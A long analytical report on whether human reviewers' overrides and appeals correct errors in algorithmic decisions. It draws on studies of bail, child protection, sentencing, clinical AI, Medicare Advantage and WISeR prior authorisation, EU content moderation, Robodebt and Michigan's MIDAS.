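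Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used this change to separate the effect of a recommendation from that of the prediction behind it. After the law took effect, decisions not to require money became about 50 percent more common in low- and moderate-risk cases, relative to high-risk cases, which got no recommendation. The law also made judges consider the risk level, so part of the increase may have come from judges who had not been using it before. Allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendation itself made such decisions 30 to 40 percent more common in cases near the cut-off.

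Albright explains the effect with a model of what a judge stands to lose. Let *P*ⱼ be the probability that a defendant who has to post money stays in jail, and *C*ⱼ the cost to the judge of jailing someone. Let *P*ₘ be the probability that a released defendant misses court or is arrested again, and *C*ₘ the blame the judge would then face. The judge requires money if

*P*ⱼ*C*ⱼ < *P*ₘ*C*ₘ

Suppose a defendant who is required to post money has a 50 percent chance of staying in jail, and the judge loses 2 points if that happens. Requiring money then has an expected loss of 1 point. If the chance of misconduct after release is 15 percent and the judge would lose 10 points from the blame, release has an expected loss of 1.5 points, so the judge requires money. If the judge can say that the law recommended release, the blame might fall to 6 points. The expected loss from release is then 0.9 points,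 so the judge releases the defendant, even though the chance of misconduct is still 15 percent.

The numbers are invented, and Albright infers this shield from the pattern of decisions without observing it. The pattern counts against the idea that recommendations work only by informing judges, since most judges were already using the risk levels. The recommendation also mattered where the risk level could have given a judge very little information. Among people accused of minor offences who had no risk factors, decisions not to require money rose by about 15 percentage points. But judges may have been doing what the legislature wanted, or saving themselves the trouble of giving a reason.

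If Albright is right, some reviewers notice a wrong output and follow it anyway. Albright quotes a school therapist on how hard it is to defy a high-risk rating: "you're just going to let them go?" An override rate doesn't show whether a reviewer who followed the rating had strong doubts, as this therapist may have, or never looked at the file.

### When reviewers catch errors

The hotline staff in Allegheny County had records that contradicted the wrong scores. In the hiring experiments, the fault was a pattern visible only across many choices, not in a single pair of candidates. Reviewers therefore seem most likely to catch an error when they have separate evidence about the case, and least likely when they would have to compare many cases to see it. The VioGén killings partly fit this explanation, since Lobna Hemid's neighbours and the school might have contradicted her rating, but the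 police had not asked them.

This is still a hypothesis, because the studies differ in other ways. The hotline staff were responsible for real children, while Kuhl and Bush paid each participant £4.50 to make 60 imaginary hiring decisions in a session that averaged about 28 minutes.

A better test needs outputs that everyone agrees are wrong. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* makes this difficulty clear.

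A bank could avoid that dispute by planting errors that nobody would dispute, such as listing somebody else's debt as the applicant's. It would use copies of old files, so that no applicant was waiting for the result, and mix them into the officers' ordinary work. The bank would randomly give each copy a right output, a wrong one or none. It could then compare how often officers changed wrong and right outputs, and use the files without an output to see what officers decide unaided.

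Half the files with a wrong output would contain a document that contradicts it, such as a letter giving a different date of birth for the debtor. If officers caught many more errors in those files, the separate evidence would be the likely reason. Officers would also write down any doubts before deciding, so that the bank could distinguish errors they missed from errors they noticed but let through.

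The planted errors would have to be rare, because officers who find a mistake in every second file will start looking for them. If the bank added eight to the 150 files its officers review each month, it would have about 50 planted errors after six months. Its estimate of the share officers catch could still be off by 14 percentage points either way. Halving that margin would take about two years, so several banks would do better to run the test together.

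## Are decisions better after an override?

A researcher can't tell whether an override improved a decision without knowing what would have happened if the output had been followed. This information is often missing from the records because of the selective labels problem described earlier. Researchers who study bail have to solve the same problem before they can conclude anything about judges.

### The outcomes nobody sees

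Courts can check an override only if it released the defendant, because they can't see how a jailed defendant would have behaved if released.

| | Judge releases | Judge jails |
|---|---|---|
| **Algorithm recommends release** | Agreement; outcome known | Harsh override; outcome unknown |
| **Algorithm recommends jail** | Lenient override; outcome known | Agreement; outcome unknown |

Let *Y* be 1 if a defendant would miss court or be arrested again after release, and let *R* be 1 if the judge releases the defendant. The court's records contain only the product of the two:

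*O* = *R* × *Y*

A zero in the records may mean that the defendant behaved well, or that the defendant was in jail.

Judges may see information that the algorithm lacks. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats this complication as central. If judges jail the people who look most dangerous in ways the score misses, released defendants are safer than jailed defendants with the same score. Assuming that both groups would behave the same if released then makes the algorithm look better than it is.

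The answer can depend almost entirely on what researchers assume about the missing outcomes. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied 62 bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. The share of judges who did worse than the algorithm could be anywhere from 0 to 98 percent, depending on whether all, some or none of the jailed defendants would have misbehaved if released.

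### Sixty-two bail judges

The city's algorithm recommended release in about 84 percent of cases and detention in the rest. The judges overrode 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain. At those rates, judges would make about 100 harsh overrides in 1,000 cases, which nobody can check directly, and about 85 lenient ones.

By law, these judges could consider only the risk that a defendant would miss court or be arrested again, which gave Angelova and colleagues a clear standard for a good decision. They still had to separate skill from strictness. A judge may jail more people than the algorithm recommends because of a lower tolerance for risk, while agreeing about who is riskiest. So they compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate:

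Δ = (misconduct among people the judge released) − (misconduct if the algorithm had released the same share)

Suppose a judge releases 80 percent of defendants, and 16 percent of those miss court or are arrested. If releasing the 80 percent with the lowest scores would have led to a misconduct rate of 14 percent, Δ is 2 percentage points, and the judge's departures from the algorithm made outcomes worse.

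Selective labels hide the second term. To estimate it, Angelova and colleagues relied on the near-random assignment of cases to judges, as the earlier bail simulation did. They took everyone with a score below some cut-off and plotted each judge's release rate for that group against the misconduct rate among those the judge released. They drew a line through the points and extended it to a release rate of 100 percent. The line's height there estimates the misconduct rate if everyone below the cut-off went free, as they would under the algorithm. For defendants whom the algorithm recommended releasing, the estimate was 13.8 percent. They repeated this for a range of cut-offs until they could match every judge's release rate.

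The study covers 37,855 cases from October 2016 to March 2020. On average, the judges' departures from the algorithm raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15 percent. About 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and 10 percent did better. An estimated 69 percent did worse than they would have by releasing the same share of defendants at random.

The judges even did worse than a policy of releasing everybody. Among the people they released, 15.9 percent missed court or were arrested, compared with an estimated 14.7 percent if all defendants had been released. This is possible only if the people they jailed were, on average, less likely to do either than the people they released.

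The main result is fairly robust. When Angelova and colleagues extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge, and assumed the best or worst about everyone else, at least 87 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm. Counting only violent arrests, or weighting offences by their cost to society, gave similar results. The comparison with chance is much less certain. Its standard error is 14 points, so the true share of judges who did worse than a lottery could plausibly be anywhere from 45 to 95 percent.

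### What the better judges did differently

The better judges did not override less often than the others, and their experience, politics and legal training were similar. Police experience was the only background characteristic with a statistically significant link to performance, and former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be among the better judges. Judges who did well in the first half of their cases tended to do well in the second.

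Both groups used the facts available to the algorithm in almost the same way, so the difference seems to come from how they used other information. The weaker judges were harder on defendants who had no telephone number or lived in another state, although neither fact predicted risk well. They were also more willing to release people when a pretrial officer had noted a danger, such as a threat to a victim, even though such warnings did predict misconduct.

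Irrelevant events influenced the weaker judges too. Angelova and colleagues studied judges' decisions in the shifts after they handled the case of someone arrested for a homicide or another serious violent crime while on pretrial release. That case provided almost no information about the next defendants, and a different judge had usually released the person. Over the next four shifts, the weaker judges' release rate fell by 5.6 percentage points, while the better judges' rate barely changed.

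In a survey, the weaker judges gave more importance to demographic factors such as race, and the better judges gave more to mental health, substance abuse and money. The better judges were also more likely to order drug and alcohol conditions or supervision, and less likely to demand cash. They may have predicted defendants' behaviour better, or they may have improved it by getting defendants into treatment. The "better" group included every judge whose estimated chance of doing worse than the algorithm was below 90 percent, so some of these judges probably did not beat the algorithm.

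### One judge in Wisconsin

A randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, seems to support the opposite conclusion. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) reports interim results from 1,891 first arrests. At a first hearing, the judge either releases the person on a signature alone or requires cash bail. The Public Safety Assessment, a tool that uses age and criminal history, recommends one or the other. The researchers randomised whether the judge saw the recommendation.

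Random assignment deals with selective labels by a neat piece of arithmetic. Consider only the people who would not be arrested again after release without bail. The judge either releases them, which is correct, or demands unnecessary bail. Nobody can count the unnecessary bail orders, but both halves of the trial should contain the same share of such people. Therefore

correct releases + unnecessary bail = the same total, with or without the tool

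If the judge correctly releases 50 of every 100 people without the tool and 53 with it, unnecessary bail must have fallen by 3 in every 100. The researchers can therefore measure the change in unnecessary bail without knowing how common it is.

The judge's decision differed from the tool's recommendation in slightly more than 30 percent of cases. Some of these differences were not overrides, because the judge saw the recommendation only about half the time. Seeing the recommendation raised the judge's agreement with it by about 5.6 percentage points but did not significantly change the share of wrong decisions.

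Ben-Michael and colleagues also asked how the tool would have done by itself. The trial had no group of cases in which the tool decided alone, so they calculated the best and worst results consistent with the data. Even at best, the tool would have required unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. Llama 3, an open language model, also required unnecessary bail too often.

Whether this makes the tool worse overall depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. If an unnecessary bail order is at least 1.78 times as bad as releasing someone who is then arrested, the data favour the judge. Below that ratio the data are inconclusive, and they do not favour the tool at any ratio the researchers tried.

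### How both results can hold

The most important difference between the studies is how they treat the algorithm's threshold. Angelova and colleagues adjusted it so that the algorithm released as many people as the judge, while Ben-Michael and colleagues evaluated the recommendations as issued. A tool that ranks people well but recommends bail for too many of them would do well in the first comparison and badly in the second.

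In an invented example, 25 of 100 defendants would be arrested again if released without bail and, for simplicity, nobody who gets bail is arrested.

| | Gets bail | Unnecessary bail | Arrested after release | Arrest rate among those released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge | 20 | 12 | 17 of 80 | 21% |
| Tool, own threshold | 40 | 22 | 7 of 60 | 12% |
| Tool, judge's release rate | 20 | 9 | 14 of 80 | 18% |

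At its own threshold, the tool makes 29 mistakes, as many as the judge, but far more of them are cases of unnecessary bail. Anyone who thinks unnecessary bail is the worse mistake would prefer the judge. At the judge's release rate, the tool makes 23 mistakes, with fewer of both kinds than the judge. So even with the same defendants, a study like the one in Wisconsin could find that the judge does better, while a study like the one in the mid-Atlantic city could find that the tool does.

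Much else differed between the two studies. The cities used different tools. The main Wisconsin results count only new arrests, while the other study also counts missed court dates. Grimon and Mills (2026) point out in *Better Together?* that the Wisconsin trial evaluated only one judge, who might have been as good as the best tenth of the 62 judges in the other study.

These results fit the wider research on courts. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) separate three questions in *Man and Machine*, their review of AI and judicial decisions: how well a tool predicts, whether it predicts better than a judge, and whether judges decide better with it. Success on one doesn't guarantee success on the next, since judges may ignore even an excellent prediction. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had at most modest effects on bail and sentencing, that judges often override them,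 and that there is little evidence on when those overrides help. The tools are only moderately accurate. In one set of validation studies of six bail tools, a person who later misbehaved scored higher than one who didn't 64 to 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

### A score that changed the conversation

The best evidence that people and software can do better together comes from a child protection trial that Grimon and Mills ran in a Colorado county from November 2020 to March 2022. Each weekday, teams of about five social workers decided which reports of abuse or neglect to investigate. For families chosen at random, the team could look up a score from 1 to 20 estimating how likely the child was to enter foster care within two years. The software made no recommendation, and the team could ignore the score.

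The trial covered 4,681 children. Grimon and Mills avoided much of the selective labels problem by using hospital records, which exist whether or not anyone investigates the family. Where teams had access to the score, children later had 21 percent fewer hospital admissions for injuries. An index of six kinds of hospital visit associated with maltreatment fell by 0.05 standard deviations. The share of children in the worst 1 percent of the index fell from about 1.5 percent to 0.6 percent.

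The evidence is good but not overwhelming. The result for the index is only just significant at the usual 5% level (*p* = 0.046), and the result for injuries falls just short (*p* = 0.068). Grimon and Mills chose the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how to combine them.

Workers made better choices about which children to investigate when they had the score, even though they did not investigate more of the children with high scores. They investigated about 30 percent of children with or without it. Investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited when the team had the score, compared with 6 percent when it didn't. The children whom teams decided not to investigate also came to less harm afterward when the team had the score.

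Grimon and Mills think the score saved workers the effort of piecing together a family's history, so they could concentrate on the new allegation, which the software did not use. The teams' notes partly support this. When teams had the score, they mentioned brothers, sisters and custody more often, and used more words that separate past events from current ones. Nearly all the benefit came in complicated cases, such as those where teams expressed uncertainty in their notes.

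The law didn't allow a trial of the software deciding alone, so Grimon and Mills simulated a rule that investigates the 30 percent of children with the highest scores. Even on assumptions that favoured the software, the workers who had the score did about as well as the rule or slightly better. An override rate would not have shown this. The workers disagreed with the simulated rule very often, and their disagreement seems to have been useful.

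### When judges want something else

In bail and child protection, most people agree on what a bad outcome is. Sentencing decisions are harder to evaluate, because a judge may legitimately care about more than the risk of another crime. In the early 2000s, Virginia's courts began using a risk score to recommend alternatives to prison for low-risk people convicted of nonviolent felonies. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) compared defendants eligible for a score with those who weren't, before and after the courts adopted it.

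Judges paid attention to the score. Defendants who just qualified for a recommendation of leniency were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed it, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. But fewer than half of the people the tool recommended for an alternative to incarceration got one. Overall, the share of nonviolent offenders who were locked up did not change, and there was no robust evidence that reoffending fell.

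This is partly because judges treated youth as a reason for mercy. Age is one of the strongest predictors of crime, so young defendants had high scores, but judges were often lenient with them anyway. Stevenson and Doleac simulated what would have happened if judges had always followed the recommendations. In the version of their paper published in 2024, they report that fewer people would have been locked up, but young people would have had longer sentences.

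Someone who counts only new crimes will see these overrides as errors, but someone who thinks a 19-year-old deserves less blame than a 40-year-old for the same theft will see many of them as correct. No experiment can settle that disagreement, but Virginia could have settled it in advance by deciding whether youth should count in a defendant's favour and designing the recommendations accordingly.

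### Hiring, probation and medicine

Evidence from other fields is thinner. Angelova and colleagues cite a 2018 study by Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li, who found that managers who often overrode a hiring algorithm ended up with worse employees. This suggests that the typical override was a mistake, but managers with weak applicants may both override more and hire worse people. Selective labels are a problem here too, because the employer never sees how the rejected candidates would have performed.

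People do not necessarily override the worst outputs most often. In an experiment by Sele and Chugunova, cited by Lee and colleagues, people monitoring an algorithm were less likely to step in when its recommendations were least accurate.

In the study mentioned earlier, probation officers' overrides made a youth risk tool's predictions worse. This finding is hard to interpret because a higher risk level can bring closer supervision. If the supervision works, the young person stays out of trouble and the officer's decision to raise the risk level looks wrong.

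In the mid-Atlantic city, a more favourable example, pretrial officers could recommend an override to the judge if a supervisor agreed. They did so in about 8 percent of cases, nearly always to recommend detention. The dangers they noted helped predict misconduct, so the officers had found something the algorithm missed. But many judges gave the warnings too little weight. An institution whose staff know when to override can therefore still make poor decisions if someone else makes them.

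Doctors' results are similarly mixed. Angelova and colleagues cite research on atrial fibrillation, a heart rhythm disorder, in which most departures from treatment guidelines had no measurable justification and many doctors did no better than chance. In another study they cite, doctors and their close relatives followed medication guidelines less often than other patients did, possibly because they knew more.

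In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025), Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues gave 259 clinicians written cases of hospital patients. Some clinicians saw all of an AI's predictions, while for others the software hid those likely to be wrong. Inaccurate predictions made the clinicians' decisions worse, and hiding them recovered part of the lost accuracy. Hiding them would have made little difference if the clinicians had been able to recognise and override them. But it also led clinicians to miss more of the problems patients had, so people don't simply return to their unaided judgment when the software hides a prediction.

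### Who benefits from overrides

Overrides can make decisions more accurate on average and still favour one group. Whether they widen or narrow the gap between groups also depends on whether the results are compared with decisions by the software alone or by people alone, because either may treat groups unequally.

The evidence of racial bias is clearest in decisions about leniency. In Virginia, judges were more likely to be lenient with white defendants with high scores than with Black defendants with the same scores. Stevenson and Doleac found no increase in racial gaps across the state, though they could not rule out a moderate one. In the courts that used the tool most, the gap did grow. According to the Equal Justice Initiative, a legal advocacy group, Black defendants there became 4 percentage points more likely to be locked up than comparable white defendants, and their sentences were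 17 percent longer. Tulane University's *AI sentencing cut jail time for low-risk offenders* describes a study in which judges rejected the software's probation recommendations more often for Black defendants, who spent about a month longer in jail on average than similar white defendants.

Angelova and colleagues estimated the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who were equally likely to misbehave. About a third of the bail judges had a smaller gap than the algorithm would have had. These judges also tended to be more accurate, which is evidence that the less accurate judges were not giving up accuracy for fairness. The shocking cases that made judges stricter harmed non-white defendants more, lowering their release rate by 10 points.

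In Virginia, judges' overrides also limited the tool's effect on the gap between young and older defendants. Young defendants' chance of being locked up rose by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants, but would have risen by 15 if judges had always followed the tool. In Wisconsin, following the tool alone would have led to more unnecessary bail for non-white defendants than the judge's decisions did. The figures for white defendants were too uncertain to compare, so this doesn't prove that the judge narrowed the racial gap.

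In Colorado, the workers and the software seem to have offset some of each other's disparities. Teams without the score investigated Black children far more often than other children, even when the children's risk was low. That gap among low-risk children largely disappeared when teams had the score. Relying on the software alone would have led to investigations of more Hispanic and low-income children than the workers investigated. The finding on race is fragile because the sample included only 170 Black children. Gaps in harm between groups also appeared to shrink by half or more, but chance could explain this. Earlier versions of the paper reported this result as highly significant, which Grimon and Mills later traced to a problem with a statistical software command.

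In the European Commission's experiment with biased hiring advice, professionals who often rejected the advice still favoured men, which is a reason not to judge fairness by override rates. An institution would learn more by counting overrides separately by group and by direction. A bank would have a problem if its officers approved 10 percent of the German applicants its system had refused but only 4 percent of the refused foreign applicants, even if all of those borrowers repaid.

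### Which overrides to trust, and how to test the rest

Overrides are most likely to help when the reviewer has relevant information that the software lacks, time to consider it, and a goal that everyone shares. The Colorado teams had all three, and the better bail judges seem to have made good use of information the software lacked. A loan officer who phones the applicant's employer can also get such information.

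The bail study suggests that most reviewers will make decisions worse if they only take a quick look at much the same file as the software. This probably applies to an officer who spends two minutes on the applicant with 563 points. Some reviewers are good despite the poor average, and the audit of overrides proposed earlier might identify them if it covered enough cases.

Where overrides mostly make a harsh system's decisions more lenient, as in Wisconsin, the institution should first check the threshold. Moving it would help everyone just above or below it, including people whose reviewer is strict. Where reviewers override because they have a different goal, as in Virginia, the institution has to choose the goal before anyone can measure success.

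It is still uncertain whether ordinary reviewers would do better with more information, or whether only a few have the skill. Banks are a good place to test this because lenders, unlike courts, can randomise decisions. In a trial, an officer who wanted to override the system on a referred file would record their preferred decision and the reason. A computer would then choose at random whether the override or the system's output took effect. The bank would exclude plain errors, such as a debt that belongs to someone else, and correct them at once.

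This design gets around selective labels in both directions. Loans would go to a random selection of the applicants officers wanted to approve and of those they wanted to refuse, so the repayments in each group would show what to expect from the rest of that group. The bank breaks even when 80 percent of borrowers repay, so approving the first group is worthwhile if more than 80 percent repay, and refusing the second is worthwhile if fewer do.

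The bank would also vary the review. For half the files, chosen at random, officers would see only the data the system used. For the other half, they would have twenty minutes, the applicant's documents and a telephone. If overrides improved only in the second half, the explanation would be information, and if the same few officers did well in both halves, it would be skill.

At nine overrides a month, one bank would need almost two years to collect 200, of which about 100 would lead to loans. Those loans would give a margin of error of 8 to 10 percentage points for all overrides together, and a much wider one for each direction of override, type of review or group of applicants. Ten similar banks could collect 2,000 overrides in the same time, but they would then have to wait for the loans to be repaid or default.

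Courts could not ethically use the same lottery, because it would jail people a judge had decided to release. They could instead repeat the Wisconsin trial with dozens of judges, randomly varying whether each judge sees the score and how much time and information each one gets.

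## Do appeals reach and repair wrong decisions?

An appeal repairs a wrong decision only if the affected person makes one and wins it. The share of wrong decisions that appeals repair is therefore

share repaired = share of wrong decisions appealed × share of those appeals that succeed

Suppose a health insurer refuses 1,000 requests for treatment, and 200 of the refusals are wrong. If 10 percent of those 200 patients appeal and 80 percent of them win, the insurer reverses 16 of the wrong refusals, or 8 percent. An appeals panel that never made a mistake would raise that to only 20. If twice as many of the 200 appealed and 80 percent still won, the insurer would reverse 32.

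Ordinary records don't show which refusals were wrong, so nobody can use them to work out the share of wrong refusals that appeals correct. Institutions usually publish the reversal rate, which is the share of appealed decisions that they change. This rate leaves out decisions that nobody appealed, so it can differ from the error rate for all decisions. Each of the three invented insurers below refused 1,000 requests, received 20 appeals and reversed 16 refusals, which gives a reversal rate of 80 percent.

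| Insurer | Wrong refusals | Wrong refusals appealed | Right refusals appealed | Reversal rate | Wrong refusals repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 16 | 4 | 80% | 80% |
| B | 200 | 20 | 0 | 80% | 8% |
| C | 600 | 20 | 0 | 80% | 2.7% |

People decide for themselves whether to appeal. If those with strong cases appeal more often, the reversal rate will be higher than the error rate. It may be lower if the insurer's worst mistakes affect people who are too ill to fill in a form.

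### Medicare Advantage

Medicare is the American public health insurance programme for people aged 65 or over and some younger people with disabilities. Roughly half of the people it covers get it through private Medicare Advantage plans. Nearly all members of these plans need the insurer's approval, called prior authorisation, before some kinds of treatment.

The health research organisation KFF gives the most complete figures in *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026). In 2024, insurers fully or partly denied 4.1 million requests (7.7 percent). Patients or their doctors appealed 11.5 percent of the denials, and insurers fully or partly reversed 80.7 percent of the appealed denials.

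Appeals therefore changed about 9.3 percent of all denials, or some 380,000, while 3.6 million went unappealed. Even if every reversal corrected a mistake and every denial upheld on appeal was right, the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 9 percent, if all the unappealed ones were right, to 98 percent, if they were all wrong. It is also doubtful that every reversal corrected a mistake because, as KFF points out, the original request may have lacked a document. In that case the insurer may have been right to refuse the request as submitted, though the patient still had to wait.

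A federal regulation now requires insurers to post their results on their websites. For *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026), KFF collected the 2025 results from six large Medicare Advantage insurers. These insurers denied 12 percent of standard requests and reversed 67 percent of the denials that people appealed. The new figures leave out smaller insurers and urgent appeals, so they aren't good evidence that appeals have become harder to win since 2024. Insurers also don't have to publish how many appeals they received, so nobody can repeat the 9.3 percent calculation for 2025.

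The reversal rate also depends on how the insurer handles appeals. In 2025, Centene reversed more than 90 percent of appealed denials, while Kaiser Permanente reversed 40 percent. Centene may make worse initial decisions, or it may be more willing to reverse them on appeal. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, and the health department's inspector general has suggested that this makes insurers review appeals more carefully. Medicaid plans, which cover people on low incomes, have no such automatic review, and they reversed only 47 percent of appealed denials.

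These figures cover all denials, whether or not software was involved, so they can't show whether AI makes more mistakes than staff do.

### The nH Predict lawsuit

The best-known dispute about AI in Medicare Advantage concerns nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need care, for example in a nursing facility, after leaving hospital. In November 2023, the estate of Gene Lokken, a patient, and other plaintiffs sued UnitedHealth, the largest Medicare Advantage insurer, in a federal court in Minnesota. They allege that UnitedHealth used the tool's predictions to end care that doctors considered necessary. UnitedHealth has said that the tool is a guide for staff and families and does not make coverage decisions.

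*No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New* (Potter, 2026) describes posts that spread online in September 2026 and gave the tool a "90% error rate". That figure comes from the plaintiffs' allegation that patients won more than 90 percent of appeals. The plaintiffs also alleged that only about 0.2 percent of policyholders appealed. If both figures are right, about two in every 1,000 patients appealed, and the share of appeals that succeeded doesn't show how many of the other 998 denials were wrong.

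Potter reports that by late September the case had survived a major challenge and UnitedHealth had been forced to hand over internal information. That information might show how often staff departed from the tool's predictions, which would be much better evidence about the tool than the number of decisions overturned on appeal.

The inspector general found that 19 Medicare Advantage organisations denied 12 percent of requests for skilled nursing facilities in June 2024, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Medicare Advantage Denied Millions of Prior Authorizations Last Year* (2026). Individual insurers ranged from 0.4 to 23 percent. Differences in patients' health probably can't explain a range that wide, but the figures cover all denials, not just those involving an algorithm. The government doesn't yet require insurers to report denials by type of service, KFF notes in *Medicare Advantage Insurers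 Deny Prior Authorization Requests for Post-Acute Care*, so outsiders can't routinely track the decisions that nH Predict is supposed to influence.

### Medicare's WISeR programme

A newer programme, the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) model, openly uses AI. In January 2026, it introduced prior authorisation in six states for services such as spinal steroid injections under traditional Medicare, which the government runs itself. Private contractors use AI to help review the requests. Hanson reports in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that a clinician must review every denial.

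In Texas, the contractor approved about 62 percent of requests at first and 84 percent after physicians reviewed the rest, according to Washington Post figures in Medicare Policy Initiative's *CMS's WISeR Model Faces Potential Repeal Following GAO Determination*. Physicians thus approved about 22 of every 38 requests not approved at first, or 58 percent, before anyone could appeal. This suggests the physicians don't merely confirm denials. But the contractor may have designed the software to approve only the clearest requests and pass on the others, so the 58 percent figure isn't the software's error rate.

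Published counts of denials conflict. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, sued for the programme's records and released about 1,000 pages. It reports that two contractors denied more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and that one of them, Virtix Health in Washington State, denied more than it approved. *His Back Injection Entered Original Medicare's New AI Review* (Terzo, 2026) cites the same lawsuit but gives 5,944 denials for two contractors over three months. Neither number can safely be used to calculate a denial rate until the difference is explained.

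Some denials look like plain mistakes. KFF Health News' *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* describes a contractor that cited numbness when it denied a request, even though James Webb, a radiologist in Tulsa, had documented four times that the patient had none. Doctors suspect that AI garbled some of the records. The contractors reply that people make the final decisions, and the head of the Oklahoma contractor says he has heard of no such errors. An appeal should be good at correcting such a mistake, whether a person or AI made it, because the patient's file already contradicts it.

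A wrong refusal may never reach an appeal. Under WISeR, a provider can appeal only after performing the service and submitting a claim, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). A clinic must therefore treat the patient without knowing whether Medicare will pay. If it won't take that risk, it can't appeal. It can instead resubmit the request, and the contractor must bear the cost of reprocessing it, according to CMS, the agency that runs Medicare. Resubmissions may repair many wrong refusals, but appeal statistics won't include those corrections.

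Under WISeR, CMS pays contractors a share of what Medicare saves, but nothing for a denial overturned on appeal. A contractor still earns money when a patient gives up, so how much this rule discourages wrong denials depends on how often they are appealed and overturned. KFF found that in 2022 people appealed 6.4 percent of prior authorisation denials in traditional Medicare and won 28.7 percent of those appeals, which overturned 1.8 percent of all denials. At those rates a contractor would lose less than 2 percent of its income from denials. Poor quality scores would reduce its pay by another 5 to 10 percent, according to EFF. The loss from appeals may be larger under WISeR, because it covers different services and KFF Health News reports that providers are already filing more appeals.

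Brown University's *Medicare's prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026) summarises the first independent results, from a study in the medical journal JAMA that compared how much care people received in the six pilot states and in the rest of the country. In the programme's first six months, patients in those states had spinal steroid injections 15 percent less often than trends elsewhere would predict, and the other targeted services nearly 20 percent less often. The gap was widest in the first three months. The researchers can't yet say whether the missing care was wasteful or necessary. Appeals won't show this either, because when a doctor stops requesting a treatment, there is no refusal to appeal and the patient isn't counted in the appeal figures.

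### Posts and accounts in the EU

Online platforms handle far more appeals than health insurers do. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a user can complain to a platform that has removed a post or suspended an account, and the platform must not use software alone to decide the complaint. The user can also take the dispute to an independent settlement body, free or for a small fee. The platform has to cooperate but doesn't have to follow the body's decision.

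According to the European Commission, users have challenged about 165 million moderation decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems, and the platforms reversed about 30 percent, or nearly 50 million. Far fewer disputes reach the independent settlement bodies, so low cost is evidently not enough to bring many people to them. In the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed just over 1,800 disputes about content on Facebook, Instagram and TikTok, and overturned the platform's decision in 52 percent of those they closed.

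Neither percentage measures how often moderation decisions are wrong, and both mix decisions by software with decisions by staff. Procedure can also inflate a reversal rate. Appeals Centre Europe, one of the settlement bodies, reported in September 2025 that it had overturned more than three-quarters of the platform decisions in its first 1,500 or so rulings. That total includes disputes the Centre decided for the user by default because the platform never supplied the disputed content, and those rulings don't establish that the platform was wrong to remove the post.

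### Robodebt and MIDAS

In Australia, people won individual appeals against a faulty rule for years without ending it. The government's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015, compared what people had told the welfare office with their annual income in tax records. Its software often spread the annual income evenly over the year's 26 fortnights. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging would show her earning A$1,000 every fortnight, including the 13 in which she earned nothing, so she would appear to owe money. She would then have to find old payslips to prove otherwise. The scheme put this burden of proof on hundreds of thousands of people, using simple arithmetic and no machine learning.

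Some of them appealed to a tribunal and won. In March 2017, tribunal member Terry Carney held that averaging alone could not prove a debt. The government did not challenge the ruling in court, but it kept averaging. The tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so other people with the same kind of debt had little chance of learning about the ruling. When Madeleine Masterton took her case to the Federal Court in 2019, the government wiped her debt, which left the judges with little to decide.

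A second test case, brought by Deanna Amato, ended in November 2019 when the government conceded that her debt was unlawful. It had stopped relying on averaging alone a few days earlier. A class action then covered the other people affected. When the Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it put the unlawful debts at about A$1.76 billion, claimed from some 433,000 people. The government had collected A$751 million of that. In 2025 it agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

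In Michigan, the main obstacle was that people didn't know they had anything to appeal. The state's MIDAS fraud software sent notices to online mailboxes that many people never checked. They had 30 days to appeal, and many first heard of the accusation when the state took their tax refund. A 2017 settlement of a federal lawsuit changed how the state handled fraud cases. In a separate class action for damages, the state argued that the victims had sued too late. Michigan's Supreme Court ruled in 2019 that the time limit for suing ran from when the state took their money, and in 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million.

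Class actions succeeded here partly because they challenged the method. An agency can settle one appeal by cancelling one debt, but it can't so easily settle the claims of everyone it treated the same way. Members of a group can also share the cost of a lawyer. The complaints from 171 French drivers that led to the Uber fine had a similar advantage. But collective action is slow, and the Australians and Michiganders who lost money in 2015 waited years to get it back.

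### What keeps people from appealing

Some people still aren't told what was decided. Hanson reports that in February 2026, CMS told the WISeR contractor in New Jersey that 459 cases were waiting for a decision letter, and learned that the contractor in Arizona had sent no letters. The Arizona contractor blamed technical problems and said it was meeting its deadlines by the end of February. In March, CMS complained that letters from Virtix were blank or incomplete. Many insured people also don't know how to appeal a refusal, according to a KFF survey cited in *Medicare Advantage Prior Authorizations Surge Amid New CMS Rules and Legislative Reforms*, a blog post by the billing company Sunknowledge.

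Late or unclear notice, as in Michigan, does more harm when appeals have a deadline, because the time may run out before the person understands what happened and collects records.

Then there is the cost. Hospitals in Washington State say they are spending more time on appeals because of WISeR, and that denials often lack a clear rationale, according to Senator Cantwell's office. For a clinic that thinks only about money, an appeal is worthwhile if

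chance of winning × value of the claim > cost of appealing

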